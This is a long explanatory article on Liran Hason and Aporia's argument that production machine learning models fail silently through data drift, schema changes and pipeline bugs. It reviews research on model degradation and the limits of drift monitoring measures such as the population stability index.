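# Liran Hason on model drift and silent failures in production machine learning

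## Who Liran Hason is and what a silent failure is

Liran Hason is an Israeli software engineer and former venture investor. He and Alon Gubkin founded Aporia, a Tel Aviv company that sold software for monitoring machine learning models after their release. A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Hason argued publicly from 2021 onwards that companies were using these models to make real decisions without a reliable way to notice when the models went wrong.

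Liran Hason compares machine learning models with conventional programs in a blog post for Aporia, now online as Coralogix's *5 Reasons Your ML Model Isn’t Performing Well in Production*. When a conventional program meets a situation it cannot handle, it throws an exception. It stops what it was doing and records an error that an engineer can trace to a line of code. Machine learning models, Hason wrote, "fail silently". In Hason's account, a model gives no sign that the data reaching it have changed, that some inputs are missing, or that the thing it learned to predict now behaves differently. The people in charge usually find out late, from the consequences.

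### A loan model that goes wrong quietly

Lending is a good example of the problem, and Hason used it too. A bank might score loan applications with a production model, meaning a trained model whose predictions it uses for real decisions. For each applicant, the model takes in a few input values, called features, such as income, existing debt, number of missed payments or length of credit history in years. It outputs a score, here the estimated probability that the applicant will default. During training, an algorithm adjusted the weight of each feature until the scores fitted the known results of several years of old loans. The bank approves everyone who scores below a chosen cut-off, say 5%.

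The distribution of a feature is how often each of its values occurs across all applicants, for example what share earn under $30,000 or what share have ten years of credit history. The model learned from the distribution among earlier applicants, so good test results only indicate how well it will do on applicants who resemble them. The ground truth is the actual outcome that the bank can check a prediction against, which for a loan is whether the borrower repaid.

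Suppose the credit bureau that supplies the data starts to report credit history in months instead of years. The model now receives a value of 36 for an applicant with three years of history. In the old loans, borrowers with long histories repaid more reliably, so the score drops from 8% to 3% and the bank approves a loan that it would have refused the day before. The software raises no error, because 36 is a valid number in a field with the right name, and the model still returns a probability between 0 and 1 as quickly as before. An engineer looking at response times and error counts would see no sign of a problem.

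The bank will discover the fault when borrowers stop paying. If it decides 1,000 applications a week and needs six months to see who defaults, it will have made about 26,000 decisions with the faulty input before it has solid evidence of a problem. A fault that lowers scores and leads the bank to reject good applicants is even harder to notice, because the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid.

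The bank and its numbers are invented, but Hason described a similar real case to VentureBeat in April 2021. A provider of credit histories had changed its data schema (the agreed names, types and formats of the fields) without telling anyone, and a customer's model began to approve and deny loans unjustifiably. Hason said that Aporia's software sent an alert the day the trouble began, and that the customer would otherwise have discovered it a few months later, when loans defaulted. He did not name the lender or give figures, and he is the only source for the story. His account makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show how often such failures happen.

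The slogan overstates the contrast with ordinary software. A payroll program that uses last year's tax rate will also produce wrong payslips all year without raising an exception. Models also sometimes fail with visible errors. In the same blog post, Hason lists data of an unexpected type as a cause of both processing errors and bad predictions.

A single answer from a model is harder to check than one from ordinary software. Anyone with the tax table can show that a payslip is wrong. But when an applicant with a predicted 3% chance of default does default, that doesn't show the model was wrong, because three in every hundred such applicants should default even if the model is perfect. The bank has to collect hundreds of outcomes before it can tell bad luck from a bad model. Simba Khadder, who interviewed Hason for MLOps Weekly Podcast's *The Business Impact of MLOps with Liran Hason*, said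 that a server that has stopped answering requests is plainly broken, but asked "what does a bug even mean in a model".

The wait for ground truth also varies a good deal. Hason wrote that in most uses good data on outcomes take weeks, months or even years to arrive. That fits credit, but not another example he gave Khadder, an Uber Eats model that predicts delivery times, because the actual time is known within the hour. The claim that failures are silent is therefore strongest where outcomes are slow. A company with fast outcomes can measure its model's errors if it compares the predictions with the outcomes.

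Dmitri Melikyan made the same observation at a conference in October 2021. In *Model Monitoring* (Melikyan, 2021), he described how unfamiliar input can produce "garbage" output that the rest of an application accepts as valid, with no error or exception. Melikyan worked for Graphsignal, which also sold monitoring, so he and Hason were in the same industry.

The teaching text *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022) describes a company that had bought a model from a consulting firm. The company's inventory staff noticed patterns in the model's mistakes and at first corrected the predictions by hand, but the predictions eventually became too bad to use. The company then had to choose between paying the same consultants again, paying others even more, and hiring its own team. The software did not report the decline, but people who knew the stock could see it. A bank officer looking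 at a plausible credit score has much less information for judging whether it is wrong.

### From Adallom's scripts to Aporia

Hason traces the idea for Aporia to Adallom, a cloud security start-up that Microsoft bought for $320 million in 2015. He was one of its first employees and told Khadder he was responsible for the architecture of its machine learning infrastructure, which covered training the models, packaging and deploying them, serving their predictions and monitoring the results. VentureBeat reported that the system reached up to millions of users.

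According to a short biography in ICON's *Batch 9* (2021), a page from a programme that introduces Israeli founders to Silicon Valley, Hason joined Adallom as a senior engineer and moved into a sales leadership role. The biography doesn't mention machine learning. It is compatible with the account of Hason's infrastructure role, since people in young companies often change jobs. But that role, which is the part that matters for the argument, is documented only by Hason's own account and by press profiles that probably drew on it.

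Hason recalled that by 2015 Adallom was running models at scale and needed some form of monitoring. The team wrote Python scripts and ran them as a cron job, which started them automatically at set times. "Nothing very fancy, to be honest, but it was good", Hason told Khadder. He concluded that engineers should not have to write such scripts themselves and should instead have one central product with dashboards and automatic alerts.

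Hason did not tell Khadder what the scripts measured, which faults they caught or what had gone wrong before they existed. He told VentureBeat only of "hard-learned lessons with data science challenges". The Adallom story is therefore evidence only that one team with models in heavy use felt an early need for monitoring and built its own tools. It also slightly weakens the later sales pitch, because Hason himself said the home-made tools did their job.

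After Adallom, Hason spent about three years as a principal at the venture capital firm Vertex Ventures, where he took part in more than 30 investments, according to Khadder's introduction. Hason says that as an investor he saw more and more data science teams run into the same trouble, though he has not said how many. This is the second half of the case, since a problem at one company would not show that there was a market for a solution.

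Accounts differ slightly on when Aporia began. Hason told Khadder that he left Vertex in 2018 to start work on the company and that it raised its first money by 2019. Two years before that conversation, he had told VentureBeat that he founded it "in late 2019". Seedtable's *Aporia*, an investment database entry, lists a seed round of $1.46 million in September 2019, which would put the first money at or before the founding. Seedtable is not very reliable (it gives the company's total funding as $31.5 million in one place and $30 million in another), but its date fits what Hason told Khadder. Hason probably began work in 2018 and formally established the company the following year.

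### What Hason said, and when

There are few sources for the early years. The first public mention of Aporia is in *ICON's SV101 program announces 10 startups for its 9th cohort* (Spiro, 2020), published on 23 December 2020. It is one line about helping machine learning teams keep their production models performing well, and it does not quote Hason. By March 2021, ICON's entry for Aporia listed the product as "Machine Learning Pipeline Monitoring", with a promise of early detection and "pinpoint alerts". The company soon replaced that label with "ML observability", the industry's term for tools that record a model's inputs and predictions, raise alerts and help find the causes of problems.

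Hason's earliest known public statements on failing models date from 6 April 2021, when Aporia announced itself to the press. All his known public accounts of the 2015 scripts therefore come six years or more after the fact, when he had a product to sell.

Even Hason's statements from April 2021 need some care, because some are company copy under Hason's name. VentureBeat quoted Hason, by email, as saying that "AI needs guardrails" and that robust monitoring was the only way for companies to gain confidence in their models. The same sentences appear in the company's launch announcement, *Aporia allows data scientists to quickly create their own custom monitors*. The announcement also contains the remark that something as routine as entering a new market can disrupt a model, which VentureBeat presented as Hason's explanation. The story about the credit data is more useful, since it at least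 describes an event.

Hason spoke to the press again in February 2022, when Aporia raised a second, larger round of funding. In SiliconANGLE's *Aporia raises $25M to grow its AI observability platform* (2022) he said that "just like software, AI has issues and bugs". This seems to conflict with the blog post, which begins from the difference between the two, but both positions can hold because models have faults like all software but lack the usual alerts when something goes wrong. The comparison with software suits managers who already pay for software monitoring, while the emphasis on the difference suits data scientists who do not yet see why they should pay for monitoring.

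Hason later gave interviews to the technology site Unite.AI and, in mid-2022, to a Taiwanese trade paper. The trade paper's article, Chen's *Monitoring tools ensure machine learning models drive positive value*, opens with the property company Zillow's losses from buying houses by algorithm. An undated question-and-answer piece in TechRound is mostly promotion. It calls Aporia "the most advanced ML observability platform" and has little on how models fail.

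The blog post that contains the phrase "fail silently" is the best single text for the argument, but its author and date are the hardest to establish. The copy on Coralogix's site gives neither. The post is there because Coralogix, which makes software monitoring tools, bought Aporia in December 2024, the last event listed in CTech's *Aporia*, an index of that Israeli news site's stories on the company. *5 reasons your ML model isn’t performing well in production*, an entry in Plushcap's catalogue of company blogs, names Hason as the writer but gives no date. Plushcap's summary begins with demand forecasting for retailers, which the Coralogix copy doesn't mention, so either the post existed in more than one version or the summary is inaccurate. In the post, Hason sorts the causes of failure into five groups, from changes in the world to changes in the format of the data, and uses only the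 vocabulary of conventional prediction models. That vocabulary is consistent with a date before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but doesn't prove one.

Hason and Khadder discuss ChatGPT, which places their conversation just after that period. It is also undated, but Hason says he shared a framework for "great ML products" a few weeks earlier, and Plushcap dates a post by him with nearly that title to 28 February 2023. March 2023 is therefore a fair guess for the recording. The interview is still good evidence for the earlier argument, because generative models come up only in the last few of its roughly 33 minutes and Hason describes the Adallom years in more detail than elsewhere.

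Two other recordings come from the same months. Techstrong TV's *ClearML and Aporia Partnership* (2022) is a video interview from 20 December about a joint product. Podchaser's *Machine Learning Engineering with Liran Hason* (2023), a podcast episode from 13 February, is mainly about how to enter the profession, but it includes a segment titled "A horror story".

Hason was selling monitoring software throughout this period, and his blog post ends with a pitch for it. With a proper monitoring platform, he wrote, "you can guarantee that your models are performing well". A few paragraphs earlier, he had called a check against real outcomes the most conclusive test of a model and explained that those outcomes often arrive too late to prevent serious damage. These statements cannot both be quite right. A reader can doubt the guarantee and still accept his account of how models fail, which does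 not depend on it.

Much of what Aporia published on the subject is not by Hason. In August 2022, Yaniv Zohar signed a post on why monitoring is essential and Gubkin signed a guide to choosing a monitoring product. An April 2023 ranking of the best monitoring tools is credited only to "Aporia Team". The earliest post that Plushcap lists with both a date and Hason's name is from 22 February 2022 and announces a funding round.

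## How a deployed model goes wrong without an error

In the blog post that Coralogix now hosts, Hason gives five reasons why a production model performs badly. One is a change in the world. The other four arise inside the company that runs the model or at one of its suppliers, usually because somebody changes software or data without knowing what the model depends on.

### The five causes

Hason begins with what he calls concept drift, a change in reality that alters the link between inputs and outcomes after a model is trained. If a large employer closes, people with the same income and credit history as last year's loan applicants may default more often. The model still receives the same kind of numbers and returns the same scores, so no software check fails.

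Hason describes another fault as "lost in translation". In many companies, data scientists design a model and engineers then implement it for production. For example, a data scientist might average each applicant's income over twelve months, while the engineer's version averages it over three. Both versions run and produce a plausible income, but the model learned its weights from the twelve-month figure, so it is wrong from its first day even though nothing has drifted. Engineers often call the result training-serving skew, though NannyML (2023), another monitoring company, uses that term more broadly for any gap between performance in training and in production.

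Updates to other software can do similar damage. The app that collects loan applications often belongs to a separate team. If that team starts asking for household income instead of personal income, the model receives higher numbers and underestimates the risk. Every number is still a valid income, and the data scientists may never hear about the change.

Hason also describes bugs in feature processing. Data passes through many steps before it reaches a model, and a change to a processing job, a queue or a database can corrupt it. A nightly job that counts missed payments might stop halfway and leave some customers with last week's count. The model logs no error. The job may well log one, but the people who read that log may not know that a model uses the job's output.

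The last cause is a change to the data schema, such as the credit bureau's switch from years to months in the earlier loan example. This cause overlaps with processing bugs, since Hason includes schema changes that come from feature processing. Of the five causes, it is the most likely to produce an error, because many programs stop when a column is missing or a word replaces a number. The failure is silent when the program can still process the new value.

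Hason's list shows that models can fail for many reasons besides a changing world, but he does not estimate how common each cause is, so a company cannot tell from the list which to expect.

### A missing income, step by step

Hason also calls a changed default value "a common source of problems". A default is the value a program stores when information is missing, and different teams choose 0, -1 or NaN ("not a number"). An example with invented numbers shows what can happen when one team changes its default.

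Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. The application form stores -1 when an applicant's income is missing. In the training data, 60% of applicants with a -1 repaid, so the model gives a new applicant with a -1 a score of 0.6. A 0 in the training data meant that the applicant had no income. Only 20% of those applicants repaid, so the model gives an applicant with a 0 a score of 0.2.

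The team that runs the form then decides that negative incomes look odd in its reports and replaces -1 with 0. For the next applicant whose income is unknown, the model treats the 0 as a real income and returns 0.2 instead of 0.6. If the lender approves everyone above 0.5, it now refuses an applicant it would have approved before the change. As with the credit histories, the input and output are in a valid format. A rule against negative incomes would have rejected the correct value, -1, and accepted the 0 that replaced it.

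The average score hardly changes either. If 50 of every 1,000 applicants have no recorded income, the average falls by only 0.02, even though the lender now refuses all 50.

### What counts as drift

For details of concept drift, Hason's post refers readers to another Aporia article, which Plushcap's *Concept drift in machine learning 101* (2021) dates to 4 April 2021 and credits to the "Aporia Team". The team wrote X for a model's inputs, Y for the actual outcome and ŷ for the prediction. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome for given inputs, such as the share of applicants with an income of $40,000 and two missed payments who default. The article distinguishes four changes:

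- Feature drift, or data drift, is a change in P(X). More of the applicants are self-employed, for instance.
- Label drift is a change in P(Y). A larger share of all borrowers defaults.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Borrowers with the same records default more often than they used to.
- Prediction drift is a change in the model's output, which the team wrote as P(ŷ|X).

The formula for prediction drift, P(ŷ|X), is wrong in the usual setting. A deterministic model always returns the same prediction for the same inputs, so P(ŷ|X) cannot change unless the model or the code that prepares its inputs changes. The usual measure is P(ŷ), the overall distribution of predictions, as in *Drift Types*, the documentation for the monitoring tool DriftWatch. P(ŷ) changes when the mix of applicants shifts enough to produce more high or low scores. P(ŷ|X) would change if X meant the raw application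 and somebody changed the code that processes it, as in the missing-income example, but the team did not make that point. The looser term "model drift" adds to the confusion, since Arize, a rival vendor, uses it mainly for a change in predictions but also for a loss of accuracy.

The other definitions hold up better against a scholarly survey. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, define concept drift more widely, as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes between time t and a later time t+w:

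P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_{t+w}(X, Y)

Since P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X), this covers changes both in the inputs and in how outcomes depend on them. They call a change in P(Y|X) "real concept drift", so Aporia's usage is narrower but not odd. They also found that researchers don't agree on which name refers to which change.

Both texts use "virtual drift" for a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Such a change can still lower a model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones. If the self-employed share grows from 10% to 50%, overall accuracy falls from 93.5% to 87.5%, although each group behaves as before. This contradicts the Aporia team's conclusion that virtual drift has not yet affected the model's performance, and the similar description in IEEE's *Concept drift* of real drift as the case that "actually harms predictive performance".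 Bayram and colleagues are more careful and write only that changes in the data do not always affect a model's performance.

The definitions also don't distinguish a change in people's behavior from a change in how their data is recorded. In the missing-income example, suppose 10 of every 1,000 applicants truly have no income and the lender gives everyone a loan. Before the code change, 10 people are recorded as having an income of 0, and 2 of them (20%) repay. Afterwards, 60 people are recorded that way, and 32 of them (53%) repay. This counts as concept drift under the formula because P(Y|X) has changed, even though no borrower behaves differently.

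Sometimes there is no earlier data to compare with the new data. A lender that accepts students for the first time has no earlier students from whom to estimate the old P(Y|X). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of change in P(Y|X) is not well defined when old and new inputs don't overlap.

Aporia's team lists the same four patterns of drift over time as Bayram and colleagues. In sudden drift, a new relationship replaces the old one at once. In gradual drift, the two alternate until the new one takes over. In incremental drift, the old relationship turns into the new one in small steps, with no clear boundary. In recurring drift, an earlier relationship returns. Some of Aporia's examples don't fit the definition well. The team's example of incremental drift is a steadily rising share price, but the price being predicted can rise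 without any change in how it depends on the inputs. Its example of recurring drift is the difference in food deliveries between weekdays and weekends, which a model can learn if the day of the week is one of its features.

### How often and how fast models get worse

Hason wrote that as the world changes, a model's performance degrades "accordingly". Aporia's team was more cautious, acknowledging that some models perform well for years while others last less than a day.

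Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how models age on 32 datasets. These covered flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 shares, delays at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They combined each dataset with four standard types of model, which gave 128 pairs, and simulated 20,000 deployments for each pair. In every simulation they trained the model on one year of data up to a random date t₀ and tested it on data from dT days later. They then calculated the relative error:

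E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A relative error of 2 means that the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes, has doubled. Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the pairs. Some errors grew slowly, while others stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, but a form of linear regression stayed accurate throughout.

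The 91% figure is less reliable than it appears. Vela and colleagues do not state how large a rise counted as degradation, and 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or shares, so the model-dataset pairs are far from independent. They also simulated the deployments on old data. However, they deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, which probably made degradation rarer. Fiddler AI, another monitoring company, omits these qualifications in its post *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*. The post also lists "Cambridge" among the institutions behind the study, probably because MIT's address is in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

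Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, used a stricter test. They trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, ran both on current patients, and counted a shift only if the newer model did clearly better. This avoids blaming a model's age when a year is harder to predict. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Of 1,010 prediction tasks between 2015 and 2020, only 98, or 9.7%, showed a shift across all patients, and 62 of those were in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted healthcare. But when an algorithm searched for the patients whom the older model served worst, it found an affected subgroup in 93.0% of tasks. Such a search is likely to find many affected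 subgroups, although Ji and colleagues confirmed theirs on data they had held back.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four unaltered models through 18 to 24 months of clinical use, and all four got worse. AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.78 for a model that predicts transfers to intensive care, and from 0.80 to 0.75 for one that predicts sepsis. In both, calibration (the match between predicted and actual risks) worsened first, while the ranking of patients still looked sound. Four models at one organisation can't establish a general rate, but the study is closer to Hason's subject than any simulation.

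A model can even get better at ranking cases while getting worse on another measure. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years, slightly above its original 0.860, while its average daily error in forecasting hospital beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every six months raised the AUC to 0.893, so the model without retraining did worse than it could have even on AUC.

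The speed of decline varies widely between tasks. A classifier of Stack Exchange questions in *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) fell from an AUC of about 0.76 to below 0.45, worse than guessing, in 52 weeks without retraining. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports that a Hong Kong model trained on patients from 2008 still reached 0.852 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data. A sepsis model in *AI Gone Astray* (2022), built to imitate a commercial product, dropped from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found that some forecasts of computer usage suddenly became much worse, although there was no general gradual decline across the 16 series.

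How much performance a model loses over time also depends on the type of model and the task. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained image models to tell male from female students in American yearbook photographs from 1905 to 2013. The most accurate models lost almost 14 percentage points on photographs from later years, while the simplest lost about 7. Most models trained to sort scientific abstracts by subject lost only about 3 points of AUC.

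Retraining usually helps but does not solve the problem. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the F1 score of fraud models fell by 24% to 30% over four successive periods. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of frauds caught. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the original but still declined. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to adjust models in advance for data the models had not yet seen, but no method consistently beat using the newest model.

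Hason's general claim is therefore reasonable for models that a company leaves unchanged for years. The insurance study suggests that a clear drop in performance is uncommon for a one-year-old model judged on its average result. Researchers who study drift also tend to choose data in which they expect to find it.

### Whether concept drift is the usual cause

Aporia's team went further and wrote that when a model degrades, "more often than not, this is due to concept drift", but they gave no figures. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Hason's own list, in which four of the five causes are faults of engineering or coordination.

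Some evidence supports it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that changes in P(Y|X) are common in tabular data, the kind that lenders use, often because the tables leave out variables that matter. That finding comes from research datasets, though, and does not show what usually breaks production models. Ji and colleagues found a clear real case in Medicare, the American public insurance programme. When Medicare stopped covering inpatient consultations, the share of heart failure patients who received one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, so the same medical history now led to a different outcome.

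Other shifts in the same insurance data came from record-keeping. Laboratories changed the formula they used to estimate kidney function and recorded the results under a new name. A model from 2017 could correctly predict poor kidney function in 2018 and still be counted as wrong, because the result was recorded under the new name. Once Ji and colleagues merged the six versions of the measurement into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models performed equally well, with an AUC of about 0.91.

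Kopanitsa also found that missing inputs, late data and changes in which features were available tracked the loss of calibration much more closely than changes in patient demographics did. The missing inputs included recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. These are correlations, and Kopanitsa did not measure P(Y|X) directly, so concept drift may still have contributed. In *Machine Learning Monitoring, Part 5* (2020), Evidently AI, another monitoring company, attributes "a major share of failures in production" to poor data quality. Vela and colleagues concluded that data drift alone could not explain the failures they saw, because some models kept performing well despite it and others did not.

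The best study of models in use points more towards problems in how data is delivered and recorded than towards concept drift, which the evidence does not establish as the usual cause. The right repair depends on the cause. A lender whose borrowers have changed needs a model trained on newer loans, but if another team has started recording missing incomes as 0, the lender needs the old code for them back. Retraining on the mixed records would teach the model that 53% of people with a 0 repay, so it would approve applicants who truly have no income, only 20% of whom repay.

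## What monitoring was meant to catch, and what it can miss

Hason proposed catching silent failures by monitoring a model's input data and predictions, without waiting for an error message. He outlined this approach to VentureBeat in 2021 and later to Khadder. TheSequence's *A Deep Dive Into Aporia, the ML Observability Platform*, a promotional newsletter article, describes how Aporia's product did this.

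### From recording to repair

A lender that follows this procedure first stores every application the model receives and the score it returns. The lender then picks a baseline, the data it treats as normal. Aporia's customers could use the training data, another segment of applicants, or the model's own recent behavior.

The baseline determines which faults monitoring can detect. In an earlier example, engineers averaged an applicant's income over three months, although the model had learned from twelve-month averages. Comparing the new data with the training data could expose this on the first day, because three-month averages vary more. Comparing it with last week's data would miss the fault, because that data had it too, and would also miss a slow change, since each week looks much like the one before. But a lender that always compares with the training data may get an alarm whenever its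 customers change with the season.

Until the ground truth arrives, the lender watches proxies for accuracy, of which Hason's main example was data drift. Once the loans have ended, it calculates the actual accuracy. It tracks these measures for segments of the data as well as the whole, because Hason found that problems often appear in only some segments, for instance among applicants in California but not in New York. When a measure crosses a set limit, the software sends an email or a Slack message. Somebody then has to find out when the problem began, which features shifted and which applicants it affected.

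According to TheSequence, Aporia could also retrain a model automatically when important features drifted, which "ensures that drift doesn't affect the business". This is risky because automatic retraining would build a fault such as the changed income default into the new model.

### The six warning signs

The post that Coralogix hosts lists six signs of trouble: dropped fields, changed data types, changed default values, values out of range, shifted distributions and falling performance.

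A lender can check for several of these with simple rules. It can require that no more than 6% of applications lack an income, that debts arrive as numbers, not text, and that a credit history lies between 0 and 60 years. The last rule would have quickly exposed the switch from years to months. An applicant with three years of history would pass with a value of 36, but the first applicant with more than five years would break it.

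A changed default value is harder to catch because -1 and 0 can both be legitimate. The lender would have to count how often each value occurs and notice that -1 had vanished. A shifted distribution also can't be seen in a single application, so the lender has to compare many. Falling performance is the only one of the six that measures the harm directly, and detecting it requires the ground truth.

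### Why a general dashboard fell short

Khadder asked Hason on the MLOps Weekly Podcast why companies could not use their existing server-monitoring tools. A common pair is Prometheus, which collects measurements from running software, and Grafana, which displays them as charts. Hason said Aporia had itself considered using Grafana internally.

His main objection was that these tools take finished numbers, such as memory use, while a model's accuracy first has to be calculated. Somebody has to write a program that stores each prediction, waits for the outcome, matches the two, recalculates accuracy for past dates and sends the result to Grafana. Even then, Hason said, the company gets a "pretty dashboard" that shows the data only at a very high level.

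Hason's case for a dedicated monitoring product is mostly about saving labor. He said that a comparison between California and New York is something "you can't really do with Grafana", but a program that calculates accuracy for the whole country can also calculate it for each state. Segments that nobody thought of in advance, such as self-employed New Yorkers under 30, are harder. A company can analyze them later if it kept every input and prediction instead of only the averages, but an ordinary database can hold those records too. Hason conceded that companies could use Grafana, with limits, and his own team had managed with scripts in 2015. His case is therefore stronger for a company with dozens of models than for a company with one.

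### The credit-data and retail cases

Hason's best evidence for same-day detection is a story, which only he has told, about a credit-history provider that changed its schema. It illustrates the sound point that a fault in the data supply can show up in a model's inputs and predictions long before any loan goes bad.

However, the story does not show that the lender needed a monitoring platform. A schema check, which compares incoming fields with a stored list, might have stopped the faulty data before the model scored anyone. It would catch a renamed column or a number that arrives as text, but not a switch from years to months under the same column name. Hason did not tell VentureBeat what had changed. He also did not say how many other alerts the lender had received, so it is unclear how easily its staff could have picked out the one that mattered.

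Hason also said that monitoring would shorten detection from months to days in retail demand forecasting. The reason for the delay must be different there, because a shop knows its sales by the evening and hardly needs a proxy, except for products that sold out, where sales understate demand. If a shop takes months to notice bad forecasts, it is probably because nobody compares them with sales. A daily comparison would help, whether done with monitoring software or a spreadsheet.

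### When the alarm and the loss come apart

Banks were using a proxy for accuracy long before Aporia. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain that a bank may have to wait twelve months to compare predicted with actual defaults. In the meantime, it checks whether its customers still resemble those in the training data. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts applicants into groups, or bins, and compares each bin's share in the baseline, e, with its current share, a:

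PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

By custom, a population stability index below 0.1 is taken to mean little change, and one above 0.25 is treated as a reason to act. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that banks use these limits without regard to how often they produce false alarms or miss shifts. Arize's *What Is Population Stability Index (PSI)?* calls them "starting points, not universal law".

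A variant of the earlier example with salaried and self-employed applicants shows how poorly the index can track a model's accuracy. Suppose the model is again right about 95% of salaried applicants, but only 70% of self-employed ones. If the mix moves from 90/10 to 50/50, overall accuracy falls from 92.5% to 82.5%, and the index is (0.5 − 0.9) × ln(0.5/0.9) + (0.5 − 0.1) × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.88. The table compares this with two other changes.

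| What changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self-employed share rises from 10% to 50% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on salaried applicants falls from 95% to 80%, with the same mix | 92.5% | 79% | 0 |
| The self-employed share rises from 10% to 50%, but the model is equally accurate on both groups | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.88 |

The largest loss triggers no alarm, and one of the two alarms is false. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, also notes that shifts detected without ground truth may not affect overall performance.

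Both kinds of error also occur in banking. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that the inputs to a debt-collection model can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make people less able to pay. They also describe a new lender that checks everybody's credit for marketing. Each check adds an enquiry to a person's file, so a model that counts enquiries rates everyone as riskier although nobody's risk has changed. The index would rise, but the bank could not tell from it whether its customers had changed or only their records. Monitoring the average prediction doesn't solve the problem, because shifts in two features can cancel out.

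The choice of bins also affects what the index can detect. In the missing-income example, the recorded income of 50 in every 1,000 applicants changed from -1 to 0. If the lender sorts incomes into ten bins of equal size, both values fall into the lowest bin, so the index for income stays at 0 even though the model starts to refuse all 50 applicants.

### Alarms when nothing has changed

Chance can also trigger an alarm. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard income dataset with 14 features. Each day's batch came from the same data as the baseline, so every alarm was false. With an alarm limit of 0.2, the stability index raised alarms on all 30 days with 50 records per batch, on 29 days with 100, and on 1.6 days on average with 200. It raised none with 300 or more.

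Fifty records spread over ten bins leave about five per bin, and random variation alone then gives a single feature an index of roughly 0.18. One small bin can also have a large effect, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025). A group that grows from 0.5% to 8% of applicants adds 0.21 to the index by itself. The paper proposes a standard error for the index, which would let a bank judge whether a rise is more than chance.

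Hason's advice to split results by segment is especially hard to follow when batches are small. A lender with 1,000 applications a week gets about 200 per working day, barely enough for a daily index. If a tenth of the applicants are self-employed, that segment has only 20 applications a day, and its daily index would almost always raise an alarm. The lender would need more than two weeks of applications for a steady reading, so it would lose same-day detection for that segment.

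The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did better in Singh's simulation. It gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size and detected up to 90% of the days with a real shift in age. Maximum mean discrepancy, a more elaborate test, gave equally few false alarms but detected almost none of the real shifts. Singh writes that stricter limits substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without them.

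Having ground truth doesn't remove the problem. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors that follow a model's actual errors, and tried to tune each one until it gave no false alarms on stable data. Two gave false alarms at every setting tried. Another avoided them only at a setting where it missed every change in one series of tests. The detectors that passed still raised an alarm when only the mix of inputs had changed. The alarm implied that the model needed retraining, although the link between inputs and outcomes had not changed.

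### Estimating the harm without the outcomes

Researchers were working on silent failure before Aporia existed. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton wrote that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" and looked for ways to make them raise a warning. They added noise to images, rotated them or removed examples of one class, then compared methods of detecting the change. The best method, which compared the model's outputs on old and new images, detected 47% of the changes from 100 images and 79% from 10,000.

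Some of the changes it detected were harmless. In one test, the new photographs showed familiar objects from unfamiliar angles, but the classifier remained accurate. To separate harmful from harmless shifts, Rabanser and colleagues needed correct labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. People can easily label photographs by looking at them, but a lender can't label a new loan until it knows whether the borrower repaid it.

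In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to detect only harmful shifts, without new labels. Their method, D3M, samples many plausible variants of a model and measures how often the most divergent variant's predictions differ from the model's own. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with the rate on familiar data. They tested it on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. The model lost little accuracy on patients admitted after its training period, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy dropped, and both D3M and the rival methods detected it. D3M was less dependable on small samples. In heart-disease data with batches of 50 patients, it caught 69% of harmful shifts on average, but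 the results varied widely from run to run.

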